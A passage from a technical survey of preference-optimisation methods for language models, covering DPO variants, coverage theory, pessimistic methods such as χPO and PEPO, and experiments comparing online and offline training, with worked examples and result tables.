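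Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which gives the two responses separate values of $\beta$ and amounts to the same loss. With the preferred response's $\beta$ at 0.1, their poetry scores peaked when the rejected response's was about 0.08, equivalent to $f = 0.8$. For mathematics, 0.01 also beat ordinary DPO, so the best setting depends on the task. Both methods give up part of DPO's derivation, because the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel only if both implicit rewards have the same coefficient. With $f$ below 1, $(1-f)\,\beta \log Z(x)$ remains.

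*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser but keeps the loss. It attributes the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where lowering a response's probability makes errors grow quickly. Sharpness-aware minimisation counters this by favouring solutions around which the loss is flat.

### When both responses should become less likely

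All these remedies assume that the preferred response deserves more probability, but a preference label shows only that the response beat one alternative. If both responses are mediocre and the model could write a better one, training should lower the probability of both.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, a work mainly about coverage, give an example in which DPO does exactly this. There are three responses, each described by two features: $y_1 = (1, 0)$, $y_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $y_3 = (0, 1)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's logits are too, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The pairs contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let the true weights be 1 and 10, so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response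 and contradict its conclusion.)

The pairs show that $y_2$ scores 4.5 points higher than $y_1$. The two responses differ by half a unit of each feature, so the second feature must be worth 9 points more than the first. It follows that $y_3$ scores another 4.5 points above $y_2$, although no pair included $y_3$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.01%, $y_2$ 1.1% and $y_3$ 98.9%. The probability of $y_2$, the preferred response in every correctly labelled pair, has fallen from 33% to 1.1%, and the policy is much better for it. A method that forced the probability of $y_2$ up would have produced a worse policy.

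Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and pairs drawn from half the responses. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the preferred responses became less likely while the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely.

The benefit depends on shared features that shift probability towards good unseen responses. In the refusal experiment, shared parameters also moved probability to responses outside the pairs, but those responses complied with harmful requests. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data, regardless of their quality. Whether that probability rises or falls depends on the set-up. In the three-response example, the response outside the pair lost a little probability. In either case, the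 pairs contained no information about which unseen responses were good.

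## What the pairs leave unconstrained

The pairs also do not determine how much total probability the unseen responses should have. Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses. Only $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear in the data, and $y_1$ is preferred in 70% of their comparisons. The third response, $y_3$, is so bad that the ideal policy almost never writes it. The table compares this ideal policy with one that writes $y_3$ 90% of the time.

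| | Reference policy | Ideal policy | Alternative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of $y_1$ | 0.4995 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Probability of $y_2$ | 0.4995 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Probability of $y_3$ (not in the data) | 0.001 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| Margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ | 0 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.08 | 5.9 |

Both trained policies have the lowest loss that these pairs allow, because both make $y_1$ seven-thirds as likely as $y_2$. Their KL divergences, measured in nats (natural-log units), differ greatly. The RLHF objective would subtract 5.9β from the alternative policy's average reward, but the DPO loss contains no such term.

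The same cancellation that made DPO possible causes this gap in the loss. Dividing both responses' probabilities by ten lowers both implicit rewards by $\log 10 = 2.30$, and this shared shift cancels in the margin, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. The alternative policy's implicit reward is 8.8 higher for $y_3$ than for $y_1$, although no pair compared them.

A low loss doesn't mean that training will end at the alternative policy. With a separate logit for each response, the probability of $y_3$ would stay near 0.001. With shared parameters it can move, and the loss doesn't correct the change. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) make the related point in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that a policy can rank every pair correctly and still give the least desirable responses substantial probability.

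### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage is a measure of how well the data include the responses a trained policy might produce. Song and colleagues use it to separate DPO from online reinforcement learning. Their analysis assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the pairs, and it uses two conditions. Global coverage requires that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

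Coverage within a KL ball requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. In the three-response example, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is 1,000 because a policy could always write $y_3$. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can give $y_3$ a probability of at most 0.221, so the constant falls to 221. For language models, a single 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half makes the global constant at least $1.6 \times 10^{60}$.

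Song and colleagues show in their Proposition 4.1 that DPO has no guarantees without global coverage. They assume that DPO's implicit reward, adjusted for $\beta \log Z(x)$, matches the true reward on responses from the reference policy with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. Real training can't guarantee this, because preference labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The assumption rules out the arbitrarily large errors on the data that earlier counterexamples allowed.

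The proof again uses three responses, but now the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$, which the assumption permits. Its probabilities for them are the optimal ones multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$, so they sum to less than 1, and the remainder must go to $y_3$. If the rewards are too low by 0.01 and β = 0.1, the remainder is 9.5%. Since the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is $-\infty$.

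Language models give every response some probability above zero, so a real policy's KL divergence from the reference cannot be infinite. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-60}$, the same policy's divergence would be about 13 nats. The proposition shows only that such a policy is consistent with a good fit to the data, not that gradient descent finds it.

Global coverage is also enough. Under it, Theorem 4.1 gives

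$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big)$$

where $J$ is the objective that RLHF and DPO share. The loss in $J$ is at most the average reward error on responses that the optimal and trained policies write. The data give the error only on responses that the reference policy writes, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the price of moving from one set of responses to the other. With $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 1000$ and a typical error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 reward points, which is no help if rewards run from 0 to 1.

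### Why online reinforcement learning needs less

Online reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The alternative policy in the example would generate $y_3$ nine times out of ten, and each time the log-ratio in the penalty would be $\log 900 = 6.8$. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it never computes that ratio.

The proof also needs a limit on the reward model. If its scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximises them under the KL penalty satisfies

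$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

This KL divergence is bounded because it is at most the difference between the average of $\hat r/\beta$ over the trained policy's responses and its average over the reference policy's responses, and both averages lie between $-R'/\beta$ and $R'/\beta$. The trained policy therefore stays within a KL ball of radius $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. Theorem 4.2 gives the bound $O(C_{\varepsilon} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}})$, which is the same as the bound for DPO except for the smaller constant $C_{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses.

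The argument depends heavily on the limit $R'$, since Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if a reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit. They also assume that RLHF finds the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates.

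The ball can be too large to help. With $R' = 1$ and β = 0.1 its radius is 20 nats, but no policy in the three-response example can be more than 6.9 nats from the reference, so it contains them all and the two constants are equal. For the 200-token response, a policy inside the ball can still give it a probability of about 15%, so $C_\varepsilon$ is only about seven times smaller than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Song and colleagues recognise that $C_\varepsilon$ can be exponentially large, but assume it is reasonably small.

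*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective never makes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of 22,000, which is large but far below $10^{59}$. The paper uses this limit to prove that the data need to cover only the optimal policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues had conjectured that this would not be enough for RLHF, because a small KL divergence still allows an enormous ratio on a rare response. They did not account for how much a bounded reward restricts the ratio, though Wu and colleagues' bound for online training does contain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ as a result.

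Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a family of offline methods that includes DPO. Their analysis requires coverage only of the best policy attainable from the data, but it also assumes that the log-probabilities of all policies stay within fixed limits. Under that assumption, the best policy gives every response at least some minimum probability, so data that cover it in the simple sense of a limited probability ratio must cover every response to some degree. Whether DPO needs global coverage therefore depends on how freely the model can assign probability to responses outside the data, not just on whether the method is offline or online.

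### HyPO: pairs for preferences, fresh samples for distance

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) restores the missing KL penalty without a reward model. In principle, one could discard every policy outside the KL ball and then run DPO on the rest. Nobody can list all policies, so HyPO instead adds λ times the KL divergence to the DPO loss. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the dataset and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
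2. Let the current policy write responses to prompts from the dataset. These responses need no labels.
3. Compute the log-ratio of each new response, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and use it as a fixed weight on that response's log-probability. A response that has become much likelier than under the reference policy receives a strong downward push.
4. Update the model on the DPO loss plus λ times this KL term.

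In practice, they sample two responses per prompt and take the difference between the two log-ratios. If the alternative policy in the example generated $y_3$ and $y_1$, the difference would be 8.8, and the update would lower the probability of $y_3$ and raise that of $y_1$.

The HyPO experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and two sizes of the openly released Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

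| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between runs. The smaller model's win rate is less certain, since it varied by about 2.5 points between runs. When the larger model trained for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did.

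A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so the test does not meet the theory's assumption about the source of the data. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO also used a length penalty in this test, so the KL term may not account for all of HyPO's advantage. Sampling also made HyPO slower than DPO, taking 18 hours for one pass over the data instead of 3.

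HyPO restores the KL penalty, but its win rate on TL;DR remained below that of PPO in a comparable set-up, which suggests that the missing penalty is not the whole problem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better to new responses. A rival explanation is that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but provides no information about which unseen responses are good.

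### What labels on fresh samples add

Online training can also collect labels for the new responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and the model trains on them with the usual loss. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the optimum. The next batch then contains more of the responses that matter, so the model learns more from it than from the last one.

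The number of labels on-policy DPO needs to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the optimum. For any offline method, limited to responses from the starting policy, the number grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about twice as many labels on-policy and, in the worst case, a hundred times as many offline.

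These results hold for policies whose logits are a weighted sum of fixed features, and for an annotator whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Fresh sampling doesn't remove the initial problem, because each batch still has to exceed a size set by $C$. If another model wrote the responses, the offline bound depends on how well that model covers the optimum. Off-policy pairs from a better source can therefore be more useful than samples from a weak starting policy. Kim and colleagues also design an artificial mixture of responses, chosen before training, that makes two rounds enough.

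### Caution about rarely seen responses

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can make training more cautious about responses the data barely cover. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.7, give or take 0.05, and another has 0.8, give or take 0.4, because few pairs include it. A greedy method picks the second, but a pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.65 and 0.40, and picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the only remaining source of error is that the method may underrate the best policy, so the data need to cover that policy well but not every other one.

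Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build pessimism into DPO by changing one line of the loss. Let $z$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$, and their method, χPO, uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

The extra $z$ comes from adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the objective. This penalty grows with the average ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. In the three-response example, the average ratio is 1.16 for the ideal policy and 810 for the alternative. Their KL divergences are 0.08 and 5.9, a much smaller difference in absolute terms.

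The new formula alone does not determine the probability of $y_3$. With β = 1, χPO fits the same pairs equally well with a policy that assigns 0.605, 0.395 and almost nothing to $y_3$, or one that assigns 0.068, 0.032 and 0.90. Its guarantee also assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by no more than a fixed amount. A limit of 10 points still allows DPO's alternative policy, whose largest difference is 9.6. Under χPO, giving $y_3$ a probability of 0.90 would imply a difference of about 910 points, so the same limit rules out that policy and keeps $y_3$ below 1%. In general, if rewards span a range $R$, the optimum under χPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under DPO. Huang and colleagues also clip the margin in the loss, but this affects only responses in the data.

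Under this assumption, and with data from the reference policy, χPO's shortfall in reward against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is the average ratio for that comparison policy alone. For the ideal policy in the example, $C$ is 1.16. A guarantee that depended on the worst possible policy would use 1,000 instead.

The paper's example shows the difference in behaviour with four responses, two of which are so rare under the reference policy that a dataset of $n$ pairs may well contain neither. One of the rare responses has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. If the dataset contains neither, it can't be used to tell which is better, and the fitted reward may rank them in the wrong order. The table shows the calculation for $n = 100$ and β = 0.1.

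| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both methods start from the same wrong reward. DPO ends up performing worse than the reference policy, and both responses that appear in the data lose probability, which is another way likelihood displacement can arise. χPO ends up favouring the decent response. A larger β would help DPO in this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β lets DPO match χPO in general. They also prove that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO does not solve the problem unless the set of available policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

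This result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues, who need no pessimism, because the two groups measure success differently. Wu and colleagues compare policies on the KL-penalised objective at a fixed β, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is a constant. Huang and colleagues compare them on reward alone. To approach the best reward, β has to shrink as the amount of data grows, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ increase rapidly.

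On TL;DR, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with both methods and had GPT-4o judge the summaries.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the methods perform equally well. χPO does better when training goes on too long or the penalty is weak, so it mainly protects against poorly chosen settings.

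### Pessimism when another model wrote the data

χPO's guarantee fails for many off-policy datasets because it assumes that the reference policy wrote the pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this assumption. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into a few separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives a response, and rescales these minimums to sum to 1.

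Suppose one policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Leaving aside a correction for each prompt, PEPO takes the lower probability for each response, which gives 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01, and rescales these to 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. The pairs do not determine the probability of $y_3$, so policies trained on different pairs are likely to give it different probabilities. PEPO uses the lowest, which makes it less likely to choose $y_3$. Taking the minimum would not help if every policy made the same mistake.

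Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. At each method's best point in training, PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama-3-8B, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a fine-tuning term. With Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Plain DPO improved for the first few passes over the data and then declined, and the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best. Held-out pairs test the same kind of ratio as the training pairs, so they leave the same things unconstrained.

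PEPO's guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is too large to be informative for real text. The method also has to run several policies at once to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that can be trained further. Barla and colleagues think the most important open problem in this area is finding a DPO-like method that works without a short list of responses or knowledge of who wrote them.

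## Experiments on why fresh samples help

In many comparisons, an online method uses no more human judgements than an offline one. The online method trains a reward model on a fixed set of preference pairs, then uses it to label new responses sampled from the current policy. Offline DPO trains the policy directly on the same pairs, but the online method usually produces a better policy.

This is puzzling because, by a basic result in information theory called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. The reward model learns from the labelled pairs alone, so the labels it gives to new responses cannot contain more information about what people prefer than those pairs do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) conclude in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model can only lose information about human preferences, and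 that sampling from the policy cannot create any.

The inequality limits the information in the new labels, but not how easily training can use that information. Similarly, a sudoku with a single solution becomes easier when someone fills in more cells, although the extra digits follow from the ones already there. Several groups have run controlled experiments to test whether the advantage comes from the fresh samples, the reward model or both.

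### The same loss with different samples

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used one loss for both online and offline training. It was IPO, a relative of DPO:

$$\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss is lowest when the margin is exactly one half. At β = 0.1, the preferred response has then become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely relative to the dispreferred one as it was under the reference policy. (The paper's main text prints a version in which a larger β would weaken the penalty, contrary to its own description. The form above is from its appendix.)

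Tang and colleagues started with four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, then used it in place of human judgement, first to relabel every pair. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online version trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label pairs that the current policy generated. The golden model also measured each policy's win rate against a fixed, strong policy. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither version had an advantage merely because its policy had moved further.

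Win rates under both versions rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, because each version was optimising an imperfect substitute for the golden model. Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with larger differences on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results came from a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting, so a lack of tuning does not explain the offline version's lower win rates.

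Online training may help because the changing policy produces a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same sequence of updates. Shuffling them keeps the responses and labels the same, but the policy no longer sees each response at the point in training when it would be likely to generate it. Overall, fully shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, although it came close to the online result on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be perfectly fresh.

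Wider coverage alone therefore does not explain the gap on most of the datasets. But shuffling also puts pairs from the strong late policies too early in training and can put pairs from the weak early policies at the end, where they may undo some of the progress.

### Better responses and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues next tested whether the offline responses were simply too poor. They used the final online policy, after 4,000 updates, to generate both responses in every pair, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these high-quality pairs barely improved the starting model.

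The theory behind IPO instead predicts that training should shift a lot of probability towards the strong responses if the data cover every response. The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is its chance of beating a response from the data-collecting policy, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the factor is 148 for a response as good as the strong policy's own ($p = 0.5$) and 2.7 for one that wins only 10% of the time. However, pairs written only by the strong policy rarely compare a strong response with one the starting model would usually write, so the loss can fall without that shift, as in the earlier example where the model gave each response in the pair a probability of 1%. Tang and colleagues also suspect that the strong policy's narrow coverage is the reason.

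They then varied which policies wrote the two responses.

| Sources of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Among the best |
| Starting policy and the policy after 800 updates | Among the best |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 updates | Worse |
| Policy after 4,000 updates for both | Worse |

Pairs helped more when at least one response was close to what the starting policy would produce. A large difference in quality between the responses was not enough. The original dataset met this condition of closeness because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses of every pair. Their offline data were fairly close to on-policy at the first update, but online training still did better.

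Another hypothesis was that offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. A policy can act as a classifier by choosing the response with the higher implicit reward. On the original pairs, the offline policies reached an accuracy of 60% to 70%, while the online policies stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to the win rate. Online training keeps replacing its training responses, so it does not build up accuracy on any fixed set of pairs.

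None of the policies ranked its own responses reliably better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an exactly optimal policy would rank them perfectly, so even the online policies were far from optimal.

These results concern a policy's accuracy and do not show whether the accuracy of the model that labels the fresh samples matters. The separate preference model was more accurate than the policies, including on responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Its advantage may come partly from processing both responses together, whereas an implicit reward is computed for each response alone.

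The results also depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the better response of each pair, online training still outperformed offline training on two of three datasets. But with this loss, shuffled replay matched the online result, so coverage could explain the gap. This is probably because fine-tuning never trains the model to make a response less likely, so it avoids the squeezing effect, which moves probability to the model's usual answer.

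The gap between online and offline training remained in larger policies. With 3 and 11 billion parameters, shuffled replay came closer to matching online training on two of the three datasets, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in larger models, though these were trained for fewer steps and are still small by present standards.

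### When online and offline training should agree

Swamy and colleagues approached the puzzle from the other side, by proving when the gap should not exist. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, and no other functions. The proof then has two steps:

1. Reward model training and DPO minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function.
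2. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy under that reward and the KL penalty, which is the policy whose log-ratios define the reward.

The example from the derivation of DPO shows the second step. The reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimal policy's log-ratios were −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. If a reward model learns these log-ratios as rewards, reinforcement learning at β = 1 multiplies the reference probabilities by 0.358, 0.973 and 2.646. The result is 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same policy that DPO found.

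The theorem holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, but it assumes that every stage of training reaches its exact optimum and that the available policies include DPO's optimum. The simplest proof also assumes that only one function fits the pairs best. If several fit equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions but may reach different ones. The theorem is therefore compatible with the coverage results, which depend on which of these solutions a method reaches.

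To test the prediction, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs, with one extra linear layer to produce a score. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the starting policy and made a new preference pair from the two that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings and number of updates as the offline version. They used GPT-4o to judge the results.

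Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, despite the theorem. In a further test, a round of online DPO improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO over the original pairs did not give the same benefit. The advantage remained when the researchers measured the training objective itself instead of using GPT-4o's judgements, so it was not an artefact of the judge.

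The data here were "online" in a weaker sense than in the DeepMind experiments. The policy generated all its responses in one batch before each round, which saved computation but meant that the data became steadily more off-policy during the round. The gain therefore did not require constantly refreshed samples.

Swamy and colleagues also tested several other explanations. Both versions used the same kind of KL penalty, so a missing penalty could not be the whole cause. The number of samples did not seem to be the cause either, since adding enough new posts to almost triple the online data barely changed the win rate. That experiment tests whether more samples make training easier, but not whether fresher samples do.

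One experiment nearly isolated the effect of the responses' source. The starting policy generated the offline pairs, and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO then roughly matched the first round of online DPO. This suggests that the earlier gap came largely from the source of the responses, but offline DPO also benefited from labels by GPT-4o, which judged the final results. Adding an online round after offline DPO still improved the policy.

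### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. Reward model training tends to find a fairly simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that function, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including those that correspond to very complicated rewards. The conference version by Swamy and colleagues (2026) concludes that the smaller search requires fewer preference pairs.

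Generating is harder because a policy has to choose each token before it has written the rest of the response. At β = 1, suppose that the first token is A or B with equal probability, and that the reward is 1 if the second token is "good" and 0 otherwise. After A, the reference policy writes "good" 90% of the time, and after B only 10%. The value of each first token depends on the average of $e^{r}$ over what follows:

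$$\text{after A: } 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55, \qquad \text{after B: } 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17$$

The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 68%, although the reward does not depend on the first token. A reward model has to learn only one rule about the second token, but a policy trained with DPO also has to learn how strongly to prefer A, which depends on what the reference policy tends to write next.

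If this explanation is right, fresh samples should help less when generating is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the maximum length of the summaries from 53 tokens to 5 and asked for two words, which leaves very little to plan. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written reference summary. A reward model would have to memorise the reference summaries to predict this score, and a model that had memorised them could also write good summaries. Here the online round brought no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

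Both results fit the explanation, but other explanations predict them too. Short responses have fewer tokens after the first differing one, so there are fewer places where probability can move in unwanted ways. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have labelled the new samples badly because it had no access to the reference summaries. Poor labels would remove the benefit of fresh samples however hard generation is.

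More direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds a different cause for this gap in accuracy. It reports that implicit rewards rely more on superficial features of individual tokens, so they generalise worse when the wording changes, and often on familiar kinds of data too. The gap could therefore appear even in a task where generating is no harder than judging.

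The effect of dataset size is also hard to interpret. Under the generation-verification explanation, online DPO's lead should disappear with unlimited preference pairs. But the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. They reply that even the full dataset may be far too small for the lead to start shrinking. They may be right, but then the experiment could not have produced evidence against their explanation.

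### Models too weak to represent the answer

The theorem also assumes that the models can represent what they need to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the models can't do this but have unlimited data. In the table, RLHF means training a reward model and then optimising exactly against the learned reward.

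| What the models can represent | Comparison on the KL-penalised objective |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| The true reward, but not the optimal policy | RLHF is at least as good, and can be better |
| The optimal policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good, and can be better |
| Neither, with equivalent sets of rewards and policies | RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
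| Neither, with one set larger than the other | Either can win |

A small example shows why DPO can underperform when the policy is too limited. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 6, β = 1, and the preference pairs come from the reference policy. The model can represent only two policies, neither of which is optimal.

| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 49.5% | 26.7% | 14.4% |
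| Reward 1 | 49.5% | 72.7% | 14.4% |
| Reward 6 | 1% | 0.5% | 71.2% |
| Average DPO loss on pairs of different responses | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.667 |
| Average reward minus KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.73 |

DPO selects policy A because nearly every pair compares the two common responses, which A ranks correctly and B ranks as equal. RLHF with the true reward selects policy B, which scores much better on the objective. Fresh pairs from policy A would not correct the error, because A produces the best response even less often than the reference policy does. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close this kind of gap even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the true objective.

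Online DPO can perform better when neither model is strong enough, because it improves the fit on the responses that the current policy generates. But in this analysis the fresh labels follow the true preferences, so they contain new information. The result therefore doesn't explain an advantage from relabelling with a reward model trained on the original pairs.

Shi and colleagues also compare the methods with limited data. They study two-token responses whose reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. A reward model can use this simplicity, but DPO has to learn the value of the first token as well, which mixes in the reference policy's behaviour and can depend on many more features. Up to constants and small logarithmic factors, the estimation errors from $n$ pairs are

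$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the difference is a factor of about 14. This supports the idea that judging takes less data, but the result depends on a method that searches for the best small set of features, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. The proven error bound for a practical alternative is weaker, at $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, which here is a million pairs. At that size, the practical bound is about 0.008 and the DPO bound is 0.001, so together they do not establish an advantage for the reward model.

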